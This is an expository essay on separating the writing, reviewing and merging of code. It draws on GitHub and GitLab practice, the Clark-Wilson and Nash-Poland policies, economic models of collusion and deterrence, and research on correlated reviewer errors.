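# Separating the writing, reviewing and merging of code in software organisations

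## The three duties and where the rule comes from

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it alone. In accounting departments, for example, whoever authorises a payment does not also keep the books. Many software organisations apply the same idea to their code, where the three duties are writing, reviewing and merging. The person who wrote a change may not approve it, and in some organisations only certain people may merge it into the version used to build the product.

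Programmers keep a program's code in a repository, which also records every past edit. A *change* is a proposed set of edits to that code, and its *author* is whoever wrote it. Reviewers see the change as a diff, a comparison of the old text with the new. The example below follows a change through GitHub, a widely used service for hosting repositories.

### One small change, from edit to release

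Suppose a card payment company discovers that its software rounds every fee up to the next cent, although its contracts promise rounding to the nearest cent. A developer makes the one-line fix on a branch, which is a separate version of the code. At this stage, nothing the developer writes can affect payments or the code other people are using.

The developer then opens a *pull request*, the page on which people propose, discuss, approve and merge a change (GitLab, a competing service, calls it a merge request). The page holds the diff, the conversation about it and the results of automated tests. It also has a summary of what is still missing before the change can be merged, which GitHub's *About pull requests* calls the merge box. Almost anyone with access to the code can open a pull request, because "read", the lowest of the five access levels in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*,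 is enough to copy the repository, edit the copy and open one from it.

The next duty is *review*, in which someone examines the change and comments on it. Read access is again enough. A reviewer of the rounding fix might ask how it rounds half a cent on a refund, where the amount is negative. Such a comment is advice, whereas an *approval* is a recorded decision that the change may be merged, which the repository can count towards a requirement. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* explains that a reviewer ends a review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes, so a person can review a change thoroughly without approving it. An approval counts towards a requirement only if the reviewer has at least "write" access, the middle level. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* adds that authors cannot approve their own pull requests.

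To *merge* a change is to add it to the shared code from which the company builds its software, and the merge right is permission to do this. On GitHub, an ordinary developer's write access includes the merge right as well as permission to write code and approve other people's changes. Unless somebody has set a further condition, the developer can merge the rounding fix before anyone else has looked at it, or skip the pull request and edit the shared code directly.

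The further condition is a *protected branch*, a shared version of the code that nobody can change unless set conditions, such as an approval, are met. An administrator chooses how many approvals a pull request needs. Even then, a developer could collect an approval for the rounding fix and afterwards add a second edit that the reviewer never saw. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings that address this. One cancels an approval when the diff changes, and the other requires approval of the newest version from someone other than the person who last edited it. Administrators are exempt from the conditions and can merge without approval unless the organisation turns that exemption off.

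Release, the step that puts merged code to work on real payments, can require its own approval. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, an organisation can name up to six people or teams as reviewers for a release, and one of them must approve it. A reviewer can approve a release they started, unless the organisation has turned on the option that forbids it.

A developer who could write, approve, merge and release code alone could change the same line to send a fraction of a cent from each fee to their own account, and no colleague would have had any reason to read it. An honest developer with the same access could get the refunds wrong and send the mistake to every customer by the afternoon. The repository's history would show who made the change in either case, but only to someone who looked afterwards.

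### From bookkeeping to computing

The rule is much older than software, though its early dates are uncertain. The City of Springfield's *Interesting facts about Internal Auditing*, a short municipal page and not a work of history, places the practice before the 15th century, among auditors whom kings and merchants employed to catch theft. In accounting, one worker has access to the assets, another keeps the records of those assets, and a third authorises transactions. A storekeeper who steals from the shelves then cannot adjust the inventory records to hide the loss.

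Computers disrupted this arrangement because one programmer could write a program that did the work of several clerks. IBM's manual *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963) held that duties should be separated inside the data processing installation as well as outside it, where other staff initiated, authorised and verified the source documents. Auditors of early electronic data processing wanted to keep programmers away from both the machines and the accounting records. IBM's advice later covered the programs themselves. The headings of *Data Security Controls and Procedures* (1976) include logging all changes to the program library (the installation's stored collection of programs) and comparing program changes with authorisations, a check close to the approval on a pull request.

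Computer scientists had meanwhile arrived at a general form of the idea. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, *separation of privilege*, is that a lock that needs two keys is, where feasible, more robust and flexible than a lock that needs one. They credited the observation to Roger Needham, who had made it in 1973. Once the lock is shut, the owner can give the keys to different programs, organisations or individuals, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

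That phrase lists accident before deception, and the second key was always meant to guard against mistakes as well as dishonesty. Saltzer and Schroeder also imagined a user who wants a file to be modifiable only if two people agree, and noted that only a few of the most advanced designs of the day had tried to let users program such controls. A protected branch that requires an approval provides roughly this control. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a second look but may turn out to be fine.

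### Clark and Wilson's policy

The fullest early statement of the rule for business computing came in 1987 from David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* argued that research on computer security had followed the needs of the military, which worries most about leaked secrets. Businesses worry more about integrity, which means that their data is correct and nobody alters it improperly. Clark and Wilson wanted to prevent fraud and error, and they found two mechanisms in ordinary commercial practice that served both purposes.

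One is the *well-formed transaction*. Users may change important data only by running particular programs, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. The idea is modelled on double-entry bookkeeping, in which every entry has a balancing entry elsewhere and the system makes both or neither. A clerk with access to a well-formed payment program cannot directly type a larger number into an account.

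That keeps the records consistent with each other but doesn't ensure that they are true. A ledger can balance even if a recorded delivery never arrived, and the computer cannot check the warehouse. Separation of duty covers this gap indirectly, by splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) retells Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, in which separate people submit the requisition, issue the purchase order, receive the goods and authorise the payment. An employee who did all four could order from a company that does not exist, record a delivery and pay, and every entry would balance. With four people, the person who receives the goods has to confirm that they arrived, and has no share in the payment.

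Clark and Wilson turned this into nine rules. Five cover what people must certify, and four cover what the computer must enforce. Under the enforcement rules, users reach trusted data only through approved programs, and the system checks who each user is and keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. Only a security officer may change these authorisations. One of the certification rules requires every operation to leave a log entry complete enough for someone to reconstruct what happened.

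All of this depends on the programs, because an employee who can rewrite the payment program can escape most of the limits it places on someone who can only run it. Clark and Wilson therefore required that someone inspect the programs for proper construction, and that the organisation control who may install or modify them. For the same reason, their most basic rule of separation bars anyone who creates or certifies a transaction from executing it, at least on live data. For example, a developer who edits the fee calculation may not run it on customers' accounts.

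Software teams today follow a slightly different rule. The original, read literally, separates the user of a program from its creator and certifier, but would allow one person both to write the program and to certify it. That made sense when a clerk had to run the program before any money moved. Much software now runs without a clerk. Once the company releases the rounding fix, it runs on every payment without anyone choosing to run it, so a check by the user comes too late. A second person has to check the code after it is written and before it is merged.

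In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) considered a version of this problem in which a program, rather than a supervisor, decides whether to approve a cheque. Sandhu reported an argument from the auditing literature that there is then no point in separating preparation, approval and issue, because a single program can do all three, provided that its programmer does not use it in production. Sandhu disagreed, arguing that the organisation should keep three programs and separate their coding, maintenance and installation so that the same programmer cannot modify all three. This divides responsibility by program and does not require a second person for each edit. But it treats the writing of code as the danger, whereas Clark and Wilson's basic rule was concerned with the combination of writing and running it.

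Security specialists examined Clark and Wilson's policy at a workshop in October 1987. Katzke and Ruthberg record that participants found it a useful first approximation, but neither fully consistent nor complete. One working group concluded that the approved programs are themselves items of trusted data. If code is trusted data, then editing it is a transaction that needs a controlled procedure and a division of duties like any other. Another group doubted whether a collection of well-formed transactions is itself well formed, which many participants thought was the hardest question of all. Programmers face the same problem when two changes, each correct and approved, break something together, and rules about who approves changes cannot solve it.

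### Fixed roles, or a new division for each change

An organisation can separate duties by job, so that some employees write code, others approve it, and nobody ever does both. This is *fixed separation*, and Clark and Wilson implied it in their 1987 paper when they said that each user should be allowed to use only certain programs.

Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), objected that offices do not work like this. They described a purchasing department where data entry clerks record invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. When invoices pile up, an idle officer helps to enter them, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated one. But no officer verifies an invoice they entered themselves, and no supervisor authorises payment on an invoice they verified themselves. Nash and Poland reduced the practice to two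 conditions. To carry out a step on an item, a person must be authorised for that kind of step and must have carried out no other step on that item. Applied to code, this is *per-change separation*, in which people write some changes and review others but never do both on the same change. The security literature calls it dynamic separation.

Under fixed separation the system needs only a list of jobs, but separation item by item requires it to record who did what to every item. According to Sandhu, Clark and Wilson thought this so difficult that it should be at most an optional feature. Nash and Poland's solution was to give each item a label with a space for every kind of step. When someone completes a step, the system writes their name in the space, and before allowing the next step it checks that the person attempting it is not already named on the label.

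Sandhu reached much the same design by considering paper forms. Everyone who handles a cheque voucher signs it, so the voucher records who did what. If Tom prepared the voucher and Dick approved it, the system prevents Tom from issuing the cheque, though he may issue cheques on other people's vouchers. Sandhu also distinguished short-lived objects like the voucher from lasting ones like the account that the cheque draws on. Requiring a different person for each of the thousands of entries in an account would be impractical, so the organisation controls the vouchers instead and allows changes to the account only through a voucher.

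A modern repository has nearly the same structure. The pull request corresponds to the voucher and records its author and approvals, while the protected branch corresponds to the account. Hundreds of people may change the branch over the years, some of them repeatedly, but each change arrives through a pull request that someone other than its author has approved.

This also explains why GitHub can give ordinary developers a level of access that covers writing, approving and merging together. That access would not keep the duties apart if separation depended on fixed roles. They are separated because GitHub does not count an author's approval of their own pull request, and the branch is set to require an approval. Most software teams divide the work this way, probably in large part because the people able to judge an edit to the fee calculation are usually the people who write that code. Permanent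 reviewers who never wrote any of it would be expensive, would know the code less well each year, and would delay everyone when they were away.

Nash and Poland had seen that staff will break the rules, for instance by "borrowing" a colleague's password, if the rules leave nobody available to do the next step. At lunchtime, the only authorised person in the office may already have handled the waiting item and so be forbidden to continue. Nash and Poland proposed a legitimate alternative in which a second authorised employee takes over responsibility for the earlier step, much as someone might cross out one signature on a document and sign in its place. The first employee is then free to do the later step. Sandhu argued more broadly that without this kind of flexibility, people regard security as a hindrance and work around it.

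Fixed separation is still useful. Nash and Poland also described the RGL250, a hand-held device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. Several thousand were in use at the time. The device sorted authorising officers into a Green team and a Yellow team, and an instruction needed one officer from each team. The manufacturer nevertheless suggested that a manager in a small branch could act as an authorising officer under a second identity. Software organisations keep some fixed roles too. Only certain people can alter a code branch's protections, and in many projects only maintainers or committers can merge. Per-change separation has its own weakness, because colleagues who constantly review each other's work have every opportunity to collude to defeat the check.

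Since the time of the bookkeepers, people have given two reasons for the rule without clearly separating them. The incentive argument is that a person with sole control of a process has reasons to abuse it, and will be less able and less willing to do so if someone else must agree. The fallibility argument is that people miss their own mistakes, and a second person is more likely to notice them.

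## Incentives: what a required second person deters

A developer's interests differ somewhat from those of the people who depend on the code. A developer who ships the fee fix on Friday meets the deadline and gets the credit. If the fix gets refunds wrong, customers lose money, support staff take the calls, and whoever is on duty that weekend has to repair it. The developer is affected too, but little enough that skipping a day of testing can seem worthwhile. Theft, such as skimming the fees, and sabotage are rare extremes of the same conflict. For example, a maintainer of the xz compression software planted a backdoor in it.

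### When abuse does not pay

Economists often treat breaking a rule as a gamble. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, credits Gary Becker's work of 1968 with the traditional view that offenders respond to the size of the penalty and the probability of detection. Suppose an author gains G if nobody detects the abuse and suffers a penalty P if somebody does, and that d is the probability of detection. The expected gain is (1 − d)G and the expected loss is dP, so abuse does not pay when

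(1 − d)G < dP.

The expected loss from a theft exceeds the expected gain when the probability of detection, d, is greater than G/(G + P), where G is the gain if nobody notices and P is the loss if somebody does. For a developer who could skim $20,000 but would lose $180,000 in salary, legal costs and future work if caught, that threshold is 10%. If the only check is an occasional audit with a 2% chance of finding the skim, the expected gain is $19,600 and the expected loss is $3,600. If the change also needs an approver who would notice the theft 30% of the time, the probability of escaping both checks is 0.98 × 0.70, or about 69%, so d rises to about 31%. The expected loss is then about $56,500, against an expected gain of about $13,700, even though the approver would miss the theft 70% of the time.

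Everyday corner-cutting is harder to deter because the penalties are mild. Suppose skipping the refund tests saves a developer a day, and the worst consequence is embarrassment that the developer would work half a day to avoid. The chance of being caught, d, then has to exceed two thirds to deter it. A light review may therefore deter a thief but have little effect on an honest developer in a hurry.

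A thief can also disguise the skim as a rounding mistake. This lowers d, and it also lowers P, because a reviewer who spots an apparent mistake will ask for a correction rather than call the police. As P approaches zero, the probability of detection needed for deterrence approaches 100%. The reviewer can still block the change, but the author loses nothing by trying again. A volunteer who contributes under a false name has almost nothing to lose, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has anything to lose.

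### The need for an accomplice

If an honest reviewer would stop code that skims money, its author needs a reviewer who will collude. Clark and Wilson admitted that collusion defeats separation of duty, and noted that auditors certify a system only on the assumption that no one is colluding. They still thought separation of duty controlled fraud very well in practice.

One reason is that the author must share the gain with an accomplice. If two people split the $20,000 evenly and each still risks $180,000, a detection probability of about 5% is enough to deter them, down from 10%. Recruiting an accomplice also risks exposure. If 1 colleague in 20 would collude and half of the others would report the proposal, an author who approaches a colleague at random has a 47.5% chance of being exposed before writing any code.

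A willing accomplice may still be unreliable. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, with 378 students in Rome who played 30 rounds in groups of six. In each round, a player could take a safe 2 units or ask for a partner. The partners each rolled a die in private and reported a number in turn. If the numbers matched, both players earned that amount. If the second number was exactly one less than the first, the second player took both amounts and the first got nothing. Two honest players would average just over 1 unit each. Two liars could both claim sixes and earn 6 units each, but the second could betray the first by reporting a five.

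Both partners claimed a six in 38.8% of interactions when everyone could see what the others in the group had reported in the previous round, and in between 9% and 12% when players saw only their current partner's last report. Even with the public record, nearly a third of interactions ended with the second player taking everything. Players who had been more dishonest when acting alone were also more likely to cheat their partners, which suggests that a reviewer willing to steal from the company is also more likely to cheat an accomplice out of their share.

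Would-be colluders can learn less from a repository than the students knew, because an approval doesn't show that the reviewer was corrupt. But the repository's history does show who approves quickly and without comment. A careless reviewer may suit a thief better than a corrupt one, since the careless one takes no share of the proceeds and can't report a theft they don't know about.

Schikora's own experiment suggests the opposite. It tested the four-eyes principle, the rule that two people must agree, on 192 participants in a bribery game. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. The official could refuse the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and pay 4 units to give the briber 16, which cost the public 24. In some versions two officials decided together. If they disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute, and if they still disagreed,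 the honest official's choice prevailed.

Officials acting alone completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs completed it 47% of the time when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they had to share it. If each member of a pair had independently had a 25% chance of agreeing, both would have agreed about 6% of the time. In their messages to each other, arguments about profit tended to crowd out arguments about the public.

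This result is a warning against assuming that adding a second person makes corruption less likely, but the game left out much of what makes collusion risky at work. Players could not report a partner for suggesting it, and a fixed cost of 4 units represented any punishment. The experiment also counted a corrupt deal as failed if the official kept the bribe and did nothing in return. Some of the increase may therefore have come from pairs keeping corrupt bargains more reliably rather than being more willing to make them. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead tested requiring two people to agree on the briber's side. It found no effect in a single round, but fewer bribes when the game was repeated.

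For evidence from outside the laboratory, Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, in which 51.4% of internal frauds involved collaborators, and a 2016 KPMG analysis of 750 fraudsters, 62% of whom had colluded. These figures do not show that separation of duties fails, because a control that stopped people from acting alone would raise the share of the remaining frauds that involve partners, and nobody can count the frauds that people decided not to attempt.

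### Who picks the reviewer

Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each part of an operation, so that people planning to collude would be assigned together only by chance. Suppose that 1 reviewer in 20 would collude. An author who knows who would collude and can choose the reviewer can get a colluder every time. If the organisation assigns one reviewer at random, the chance of getting a colluder is 5%. If it assigns two independently, the chance that both would collude is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%.

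The second calculation assumes a large pool of reviewers who decide independently. In a pool of exactly 20 with one colluder, two different reviewers can never both be corrupt. But in a close team, the true figure could be well above 0.25%, because friends may be corrupt together and people who talk can persuade each other, as Schikora's pairs showed.

A patient author can also wait for a corrupt reviewer to be assigned. Someone who opens five legitimate pull requests a week will draw the one corrupt reviewer about every four weeks, and can then add the skim to that pull request before the accomplice approves it. If two reviewers are drawn at random and both must be corrupt for the skim to pass, the average wait is 400 pull requests, or about a year and a half. To close this gap, the organisation would have to draw the reviewer after the last edit, and draw again if the author edits further.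 Cancelling an approval when the diff changes, which GitHub offers, is not enough, because the same accomplice can approve again.

Few teams go this far. On Gerrit, another code review tool, authors invite their own reviewers, who may not respond, according to *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018). GitLab built a tool that suggests reviewers to its staff at random. GitLab's *play reviewer roulette* (2018) gave reasons such as spreading the work, teaching people about unfamiliar code and reducing any unconscious bias authors may have towards certain reviewers. But GitLab's *Getting your merge request reviewed, approved, and merged* told authors to override the suggestion if they thought someone else was a better fit, and the newer *Code Review Guidelines* still let them.

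Letting authors choose their reviewer makes sense when they are honest, since a randomly chosen reviewer who doesn't know the fee calculation might approve the skim in good faith. But it also lets a corrupt author choose who reviews the change. An organisation can get most of the benefits of both chosen and random review by requiring two reviewers, one chosen by the author and one drawn at random. A corrupt author then has the same 5% chance of success as with a single random reviewer, and an honest author still gets an expert.

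### What the reviewer gains by approving

Most reviewers are mainly busy, and the discussion so far of honest and corrupt reviewers has left this out. Reading a change carefully might take an hour away from their own work. The author gets the credit if the change succeeds, while customers never learn about a defect the reviewer prevented. Refusing approval may also annoy a colleague who will soon be reviewing the reviewer's code.

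Doğan and Tüzün (2022), in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, describe two habits that follow from this. One is the "looks good to me" review, in which the reviewer approves a change after barely reading it. The other is "review buddies", in which an author keeps going back to the same reviewer, perhaps a close friend, because it is convenient. They asked 32 experienced developers from their professional network to rate how often they met each habit, on a scale from 1 to 5. Twenty-one gave review buddies at least 3, and 15 gave "looks good to me" reviews at least 3. They also cite a study of the open-source project OpenStack, in which some developers looked out for their friends instead of the project.

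Some reciprocity between contributors and reviewers is healthy. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which examines pull requests written with AI, treats review as an exchange in which contributors put effort into preparing and explaining a change, and reviewers offer attention, feedback and mentoring. Reciprocity becomes a problem when reviewers give the approval itself as a favour.

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, the economist Jean Tirole (1985) analysed a similar problem in factories and government contracting. He imagined a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty, and an engineer who inspects a sample and reports the number of faults to the employer. The employer cannot base pay on the true quality of the parts, so it relies on the report. If the worker and engineer have no secret dealings, the solution is easy. The employer pays the engineer a fixed wage, which gives the engineer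 no reason to lie, and cuts the worker's pay when the engineer reports more faults.

If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two can share the money the worker saves from every fault the engineer leaves out of the report. In Tirole's simplest case, this makes the report worthless, and the employer would do better not to hire an engineer.

Tirole noted that the secret rewards are usually not money. When colleagues take turns writing and reviewing, the reward can be another approval. Two developers who approve each other's changes unread each save an hour per review. An auditor would find no payment, and the log would show an ordinary approval on every change. Tirole also argued that long relationships make such arrangements easier to enforce, which helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. Assigning reviewers at random disrupts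 these relationships on a smaller scale, because a reviewer who approves a change unread cannot count on its author to review their next change.

The supervisor and the worker can also collude before the inspection. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop monitoring, rather than one who monitors and then misreports the result. They found that the employer can ignore this kind of collusion where supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. In code review, this supports keeping changes small, since a reviewer who can read a diff in five minutes saves little time by not reading it.

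One remedy in Tirole's model is for the employer to tie the inspector's pay to a later outcome that reveals part of the true quality. GitLab's current guidelines attach a similar consequence that doesn't involve pay, warning that maintainers may be called in to help when a change they approved causes an incident. One of Doğan and Tüzün's respondents worked at a company that expected reviewers to approve only what they would be comfortable committing under their own name, and considered lax approvals when deciding promotions. The weakness of relying on later outcomes is that most careless approvals do no visible harm, and a well-hidden skim might never cause an incident.

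Paying developers to review code can make their reviews less careful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides attention among several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Rewarding one task draws effort away from the rest. If a company gives bonuses for merged changes and cannot tell a careful review from a careless one, developers who spend time reviewing carefully earn smaller bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract may then be a fixed wage, even though one of the tasks is easy to measure. A bonus for each review would not solve the problem, because developers could earn more by approving changes faster.

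This casts some doubt on *TrustChain-Review* (2026), a proposed system for AI-assisted review that keeps records on a blockchain. It identifies superficial approval as a threat and proposes to counter it with rewards, penalties, reputation effects and requirements for evidence. Such a scheme is limited by the quality of its evidence. If it rewards comments, reviewers will write comments, but someone will still have to judge whether they understood the code.

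Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that an employer can also encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it, and that organisations often use restrictions where they cannot measure performance well. A required approval is one such restriction. The company cannot easily pay for the absence of hidden defects, so it forbids authors to merge alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, which for software teams would mean permanent reviewers on flat pay. Teams whose developers review each other's code depart from this advice, and their incentives to review are weaker as a result.

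### Distrust, delay and blame

Honest developers have reason to resent the requirement for a second person. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the four-eyes principle as one of six examples to discuss anti-corruption measures that critics have called costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. If a company treats developers as suspects, they may feel less loyal to it, and loyalty probably prevents more theft than review does.

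The delay is easier to estimate. A company that merges 5,000 changes a year and spends half an hour reviewing each one uses 2,500 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year, and authors lose more time waiting. If only one or two of those changes would have been thefts, deterrence alone can justify reviewing code that moves money or controls access, where G is large, but not every change. Reviewing the rest is worthwhile only if it catches enough honest mistakes.

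GitLab's guidelines let an author skip the first reviewer and go directly to a maintainer when a change is small and straightforward, such as a well-understood change to fewer than five lines of logic. The maintainer must still approve it, which matters because code that skims money could fit on one line.

The charge of distrust is strongest when the rule binds only some people, because it then singles them out. If senior staff are exempt, junior developers can see that they are trusted less. Exempting senior staff is also unwise because, in the KPMG analysis that Andrighetto and colleagues cite, fraudsters who colluded tended to be more senior, and to have worked longer at the company, than those who acted alone.

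Requiring a second person also protects honest developers. If fees go missing and one developer wrote, approved, merged and released the code, that developer is the obvious suspect and will struggle to prove that the loss came from a rounding mistake. A reviewer's questions and the author's answers make the innocent explanation easier to believe. The rule also lets a developer truthfully tell a manager who wants an untested change released tonight, or a criminal making threats, that one person cannot do it alone.

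When an honest mistake gets through review, the author need not carry the blame alone. Under GitLab's guidelines, a maintainer who approves a change takes responsibility "alongside the author". Shared blame can weaken both people's incentives, since the author may test less, expecting the reviewer to catch mistakes, and the reviewer may read less carefully, assuming the author has tested. GitLab limits this by giving them different duties. The author is responsible for finding the best solution and must confirm that no known bugs remain before asking a maintainer to review the change. The maintainer is responsible for ensuring that it reasonably meets the project's standards. This division is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion that each task should be the responsibility of just one person.

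## Fallibility: what a second judgement catches

GitLab asks authors to confirm that a change has no known bugs before a maintainer reviews it. An honest author can confirm this and still submit a bug they haven't noticed. A second person is therefore useful even in a team where nobody steals, cuts corners or trades favours, as long as people make mistakes and the second person doesn't make all the same ones.

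### Why authors miss their own errors

An author who rereads a change knows what it is supposed to do, and can easily see what they intended instead of what they wrote. For example, a developer who fixes the rounding of fees is thinking about positive amounts. On rereading, the developer sees a line that rounds to the nearest cent, because that is what they meant to write. A colleague has to work out from the line itself what it does, including what it does to a refund, which is a negative amount.

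Psychologists have looked for this effect in ordinary prose, but the evidence is not strong. In *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, Daneman and Stainton (1993) reported that students had more trouble detecting errors in their own essays than in other people's. In *Revisiting the self-generation effect in proofreading*, Burgoyne and colleagues later recorded readers' eye movements and found no reliable difference. Proofreading is also an imperfect comparison with code review, because a misspelt word is wrong whatever the writer meant, while the rounding line is wrong only in relation to a contract, which its author may have misread.

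The evidence about testing is firmer. Developers usually test their own changes, and they tend to choose cases they expect to work. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues reviewed their own studies in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (1993) and reported that testers ran about four times as many tests designed to show that a program works as tests that challenge it. For the fee fix, a confirming test would enter 10.4 cents and expect 10, while a challenging one would try a refund of exactly 10.5 cents or a payment with no amount. Expertise and a complete specification seemed to reduce the bias, but skilled computer scientists still showed it. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the research, links the same habit to more defects in released software. It also describes programmers who misidentify the cause of a failure when debugging because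 they look for evidence of the cause they already suspect.

An author who misunderstands a requirement will not find the mistake by writing more tests. If the author believes the contract requires rounding half a cent up on refunds, when it requires rounding down, the code and the tests will contain the same mistake and every test will pass. Only someone who reads the contract differently will notice the mistake.

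Review can work even if authors are no worse than anyone else at finding their own errors. A colleague who is equally careless overall will still help if they notice some errors the author missed. But the author has already reread and tested the code, so the defects that reach a reviewer are likely to be harder to see than the average mistake.

### Two approvals, or either of two

Reviewers can approve a defective change or send back a good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out how these two kinds of error combine when more than one person decides. They were comparing whole economies. In a "hierarchy", two bureaus must approve a project in turn. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can accept a project, so one that the first refuses can go to the second.

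The model applies to code with little modification. Suppose that a reviewer passes a certain kind of change with probability p, and that two reviewers judge independently. If both must approve, the change gets through with probability p². If either may approve, it fails only when both refuse, so it gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p). Unless p is 0 or 1, p² is smaller than p and p(2 − p) is larger, so requiring both approvals lowers the pass rate for good and bad changes alike, while accepting either one raises it.

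Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and each reviewer passes 95% of the good changes and 40% of the defective ones.

| Rule | Defective changes merged | Good changes sent back |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 |
| One reviewer must approve | 40 | 45 |
| Two reviewers must both approve | 16 | about 88 |
| Either of two reviewers may approve | 64 | about 2 |

A team can end up with a rule that one reviewer's approval is enough, even if nobody chose it. If authors can take a refused change to another reviewer who doesn't know about the refusal, two reviewers let through more defective changes than one would alone. Adding reviewers makes review stricter only if a refusal from any one of them blocks the change.

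If two people read every change anyway, requiring both approvals instead of either one affects only the changes they disagree about. In the example, these are roughly 86 good changes and 48 defective ones, and requiring both approvals holds them all back. That is the better rule if merging a defective change does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as sending back a good one (86 divided by 48).

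Code that handles payments should easily meet that threshold. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a refusal is final, and the organisation loses everything the project would have earned. But when a reviewer wrongly refuses a code change, the author usually has to explain it and loses a few hours before somebody merges it.

Sah and Stiglitz leaned towards polyarchy because the conditions favouring it seemed more plausible to them. They had investment projects in mind and assumed that most ideas are unprofitable. They found that polyarchy does relatively well when screening is tight and discriminates sharply between good and bad projects. A hierarchy does better when screeners, like the reviewers in the example, pass nearly all the good projects and many of the bad ones.

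Their concern about lost opportunities still applies to unusual changes. A second required approval lowers the pass rate from p to p², a drop of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The pass rate falls from 95% to about 90% for a routine change, but from 50% to 25% for a change that divides reviewers evenly. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) suspected that layers of approval especially disadvantage unfamiliar ideas. Sah's examples include Black and Scholes's famous paper on pricing financial derivatives, which two journals rejected before one of them reversed its decision. A developer who proposes to replace the whole fee calculation may meet the same resistance. Sah added that people stop producing unfamiliar ideas if organisations almost always reject them.

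Sah also gave a general rule, which is to require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting on average. In the example, one reviewer approves 855 good changes and 40 defective ones, or about 21 to 1. Two reviewers both approve about 812 good changes and 16 defective ones, or about 51 to 1. If a defect in the fee calculation costs 30 times as much as a good change gains, merging is justified after two approvals but not after one.

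### When both reviewers miss the same defect

The figure of 16 comes from multiplying 40% by 40%, which is correct only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. But colleagues share training, habits and assumptions about the product, and both reviewers read the same explanation from the author.

Let q be the probability that a reviewer misses a defective change, and let r be the correlation between two reviewers' misses. This is 0 if the misses are unrelated, and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same changes. The probability that both miss a defect is then

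q² + r·q(1 − q).

The first term is the result for independent reviewers, and the second is what correlation adds. With q at 0.4, the sum is 0.16 + 0.24r. At a correlation of 0.5, the two reviewers let through 28 of the 100 defective changes instead of 16, because the second reviewer catches only 12 of the 40 that got past the first. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches none of the 40.

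Reviewers can tend to miss the same defects without ever talking to each other. Suppose half of the defects are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all defects. If two reviewers work separately, 1% of the obvious defects and 49% of the subtle ones get past both, which is 25% of all defects. The correlation between their misses is nearly 0.4, and it arises only because some defects are harder to see than others.

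The best-known experiment on this question studied people writing code, not reviewing it. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threat and, if so, signals the launch of an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a program they trusted.

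Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and one program from the University of California at Irvine failed on every one of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

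Some of the faults were slips, such as an index `i` where the programmer needed a `j`. The faults that programs shared tended to be misunderstandings. The program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot about 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer works with limited precision. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding could read this code carefully and find nothing wrong.

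About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One of several explanations Knight and Leveson suggested was that compilers and tests catch individual slips but leave shared misconceptions behind. If so, code review would be less effective, because reviewers usually see a change after its author has tested it. Most of the programs were more reliable than the students who wrote them had guessed, so the students suspected that something might be wrong but could not find it.

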